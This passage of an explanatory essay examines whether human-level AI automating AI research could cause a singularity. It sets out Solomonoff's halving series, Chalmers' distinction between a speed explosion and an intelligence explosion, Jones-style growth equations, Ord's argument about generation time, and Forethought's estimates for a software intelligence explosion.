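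A human-level AI would also fit neither simulation well. In both, machines take over tasks one after another, at a pace based on their past improvement. An AI that could do any mental task would remove a large group of weak links within the few years it took to build enough copies. The remaining work would be mostly physical tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient through the night, and tasks that customers want a person to do.

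How long growth stayed high would then depend heavily on robots. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared general-purpose robots' dexterity to an extremely drunk person's, and estimated that manufacturers made only about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. They expected better AI to solve much of the problem of controlling robots. They also noted that solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total production. If robots did the same until factories made a billion a year, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500.

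## Whether AI that improves AI would reach a singularity

In the strictest sense, a singularity is growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed date. An economy that grew by 50 percent a year forever would soon be enormous, but it would not meet this definition because its size would still be finite on any given date. The simplest argument that AI could cause a singularity relies entirely on speed and does not require machines smarter than people.

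### Two years, one year, six months

Engineers have made computers faster at a fairly regular pace for decades. Suppose that human-level AIs take over this work at a time when it takes two years to double computing speed. After the first doubling, the AIs run on the new machines and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

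2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The doublings never take more than four years in total, however many there are. Computing speed would therefore pass every finite level by the end of the fourth year.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses this series to explain an idea he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) had reached a similar result with equations that include the number of researchers. He reasoned that society could buy extra computer scientists because a trained machine's memory would be cheap to copy. He assumed that the price of computing, which was then halving every four years, would fall at a rate proportional to the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial.

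The time to a singularity grows much more slowly than the budget shrinks. If society spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, as many artificial computer scientists as there were human ones, the number of artificial ones would become infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. In the 11-year case, he thought the scientific community could still grow at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to giving humanity relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers in a single year.

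The roboticist Hans Moravec later put the argument into a few lines of algebra. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, the same assumption leads to infinite speed on a fixed date.

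### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls Solomonoff's process a speed explosion, to distinguish it from the intelligence explosion that Good described. He points out that the two are logically independent. A speed explosion alone could produce an AI that has ordinary human ability but thinks a million times as fast as a person. In an intelligence explosion without extra speed, each AI would design a more intelligent successor, but each design would take as long as the last.

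The second process could be slow. If each generation took two years and was 10 percent more intelligent than the last, ten generations would take 20 years and raise intelligence about 2.6-fold. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, as Chalmers then imagines, the same ten generations would take just under four years. Infinitely many more would follow before the four years were up, so speed can turn a modest rate of improvement into a singularity.

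Chalmers accepts that physical limits would keep speed and intelligence from growing to infinity. He sees no reason to think that human thought is close to those limits, so both might still go far beyond the human range in a short time.

### An explosion of labour

Recent work on AI research uses an equation that economists developed to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

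- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many human-level researchers a given amount of computation can run.
- dA/dt is the rate at which that efficiency rises.
- C is the amount of computation that runs the AI researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes exponent, which is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress.
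- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The equation comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, in which the rate of progress is δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β) and L is the number of researchers. If all the researchers are AIs, L equals C × A, and substituting this gives the equation above.

When efficiency rises, the same chips can run more researchers, which speeds up progress, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows it down. If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises over time and growth is singular. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the rate falls.

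Small differences in the exponents change the outcome greatly. The table assumes that efficiency doubles every six months at the start.

| λ | β | Efficiency after three years | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | Already past every finite level | 2.9 years |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 216 times the original | 7.2 years |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 64 times | None |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 17 times | None |

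Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that if a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to itself raised to the power (n + 1)/n, it becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100. Mathematically, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but if the exponent is only slightly above 1, the singularity is so far off that other limits would probably apply first.

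Economists have often chosen equations that rule out infinite growth in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thinks this goes too far. A model that predicts infinity on some date may still describe the years before then well, even if a factor it leaves out eventually dominates.

The condition that λ must exceed β applies when the owner uses greater efficiency to run more copies. Running the same copies faster instead would avoid the stepping-on-toes effect. If everything else in their research sped up equally, the exponent on A would be 2 − β, and growth would be singular for any β below 1, which is an easier condition to meet. But a model's output speed depends on memory and delays between chips as well as software efficiency, so the owner could not turn every efficiency gain into speed.

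In the equation, the number of copies of a human-level AI multiplies while each copy's ability stays at 1, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also try to design better minds and would presumably do so whenever that was the better use of their time. However, the equation has no term for the time researchers must wait for experiments, and this omission favours an explosion.

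### Why the length of each step matters

The equation also assumes that every gain immediately starts to produce further gains. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build or train a new system with it, and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. In AI research, the generation time can be months or years.

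Once improvement comes in steps, large gains alone cannot produce a singularity. If every step takes a year, only ten steps can happen in ten years. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite too. Ord proves that growth is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times of an endless series of steps add up to a finite total.
- The improvements from those steps add up to more than any finite amount.

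The table compares two processes that start at level 2. In one, each step takes a year and squares the current level. In the other, the first step takes a year, each later step takes half as long as the one before, and every step adds 1 to the level.

| Time | One-year steps, squaring | Halving steps, adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 years | 4 | 4 |
| 1.75 years | 4 | 5 |
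| 2 years | 16 | Past every finite level |
| 3 years | 256 | |
| 5 years | 4.3 billion | |

Only the process whose steps halve in length produces a singularity, even though its gains never get larger. The squaring process grows faster than any exponential, but its level is finite on every date. Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the usual outcome when growth speeds up but the steps cannot become arbitrarily short. In the continuous equations, this outcome occurs only in a narrow range of cases.

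A singularity also requires the time per generation to shrink quickly. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth is n times as fast. The generations then take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, they take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and the total approaches about 3.3 years. Ord credits Moravec with finding that speed must rise somewhat faster than in proportion to the number of generations.

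Growth that leads to a singularity can be less dramatic than growth that doesn't. After 50 steps, each taking half as long as the one before, the second process in the table would have reached only level 52, and the fiftieth step would have to take 56 billionths of a second. A real process would fail long before that. The squaring process, which has no singularity, could transform the world within five years.

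Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly unless the model also changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these steps considerably, but each would probably still take some minimum time.

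A minimum time for each doubling would prevent the singularity in Solomonoff's series but still allow very rapid growth. Suppose that manufacturing the new chips takes three months of every doubling, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching three months each. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers would be eight times as fast as at the start. After ten years they would be about 67 million times as fast, if nothing else slowed progress.

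Ord expects an explosion of this kind to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over the research and shortens the generation time, the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could come from the algorithms, the chips or the data, and it need not be the highest intelligence possible.

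Nobody could identify a singularity from a few years of data. If an AI's score on some measure rose by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, this would be a sign of a coming singularity under older models. If that pattern continued for a year, the score would rise about 310-fold, but it would never become infinite. The doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic therefore fits accelerating growth with or without a singularity, as well as a single jump to a faster pace. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative.

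### How fast and how far software could go

Forethought has tried to estimate whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Its example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total.

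Progress accelerates if doubling efficiency takes less than a doubling of the total research effort to date, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AIs. Forethought uses r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when that total doubles, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the growth equation, r equals λ divided by β, so this is the same as λ being greater than β.

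Estimates of r from past data fall on both sides of that line. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised its figure to between 1 and 4, partly to allow for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computation for experiments, which would stop growing if the number of chips stayed fixed.

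Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the software level in the continuous model becomes infinite in less than three months.

In practice, developers would have to train new models to benefit from many of these improvements. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that this would make acceleration take only about 20 percent longer. In its central case without retraining, software has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time, because the developer uses one doubling to train an equally good model in half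 the time.

That estimate assumes that developers shorten training gradually as research speeds up. If AI took over the research suddenly, while training still took months, the delay would be larger. The next table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in Forethought's simple model. The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training takes 30 days at first | Training takes 100 days at first |
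|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In what it calls a rough note, Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training has already become much shorter or developers find large improvements that need no retraining. The note's model assumes continuous retraining with no minimum training time, so by Ord's theorem its dates for reaching infinity should not be taken literally. The earlier parts of its curves could still be about right.

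The need for better training data might cause a further delay. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now improve their training data with the help of human experts and human-built software. An AI already better than people would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. A pure labour explosion would largely avoid the problem, because it only requires doing the same human-level work with less computation.

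AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips and building more chip factories, as well as by improving software. Leaving out regulation and conflict, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent if AI also designs chips, and 90 percent if robots also build the factories. The more likely routes have longer delays, because new software needs months of training, a new stock of chips takes many months to produce, and factories take years to build.

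They also estimate how far each kind of progress could go before it hit physical limits. Better software might be equivalent to using up to a trillion times more computation for training. Better chips could multiply that by another million, and more chips could multiply it by 100,000 with the energy available on Earth. They think the combined effect of hardware and software on training could, at the fastest, double about every day, compared with about every three months recently.

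The estimates of these limits are little more than informed guesses. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, based theirs largely on interviews about how much more efficient than the brain an AI could become. In the online discussion, one of them agreed that the uncertainty was much greater than their simulations allowed for, and that very large explosions should be given a higher probability. All the estimates are still finite, so nobody at Forethought predicts a literal infinity.

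### Which meanings of the word fit

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, listed nine meanings that writers have given to "technological singularity". The table applies these meanings, along with Bostrom's verticality, to AIs whose ability stays at the human level.

| Meaning | Speed | Copying | Shared learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerating change | Yes, while each generation makes the next one faster | Yes, while copies multiply | Only by making copies more useful |
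| Verticality | In fields that are mostly thinking | If the work divides well | Not alone |
| Intelligence explosion | Only as a cause | Only as a cause | Only as a cause |
| Superintelligence | In a weak sense | As a group | Possibly |
| Prediction horizon | In a loose sense | In a loose sense | Possibly |
| Phase transition to new forms of organisation | Not alone | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis brought on by complexity | Could contribute | Could contribute | Could contribute |
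| Inflexion point, where acceleration gives way to slowing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite progress | Only if steps shrink to nothing | Not alone | Not alone |

Some of these meanings of "singularity" are so easy to satisfy that meeting them would show little. Computers already help engineers design better computers, so technology has improved itself for decades. Any surge that eventually levels off passes through an inflexion point. Sandberg's definition of accelerating change includes steady exponential growth, which the world economy has now.

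Infinite progress is at the other extreme, and Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered it plausible. Of the three advantages, speed comes closest to producing it because it can shorten every step of thinking. Copying can shorten only the parts of a step that can be divided among copies. Shared learning could remove the time each copy spends learning its job, but not the rest of the step.

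Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a program stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its failures would be infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the AI might still be worse than people at other tasks.

Chalmers takes the core meaning of "singularity" to be Good's intelligence explosion. Extra speed and extra copies do not count as one, because they do not make the AI more intelligent. They could start one if enough fast AI researchers could find a better design, as Bostrom expected and More doubted. Shared learning is harder to classify. An AI that pooled the experience of every profession would know far more than any person, and would therefore probably be better at many tasks. It would then no longer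 be the human-level AI assumed at the start.

The prediction horizon also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, which Chalmers calls the loose sense of "singularity", ever faster change has consequences that nobody can predict. Millions of fast researchers could cause such change, since decades' worth of new technology might arrive in the two years a government takes to pass a law. The stronger version, Vinge's, requires minds that people cannot understand. Speed alone would not produce such minds, but merging copies might.

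Copying and sharing fit best with the idea of a phase transition. Some writers on evolution apply this idea to the point when separate units become parts of a larger whole with its own system of control, as single cells did in the first animals. Patel's firm, with copies of one mind in every job and a central model that absorbs what they learn, would change how work is organised in a similar way. This change could happen without an explosion in intelligence or a vertical curve.

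Whether progress counts as vertical depends on how steep the curve has to be. Steady progress at ten times the old pace, as on Hall's redated curve, would not be a singularity in any mathematical sense, but Ord thinks it could still be dangerously fast.
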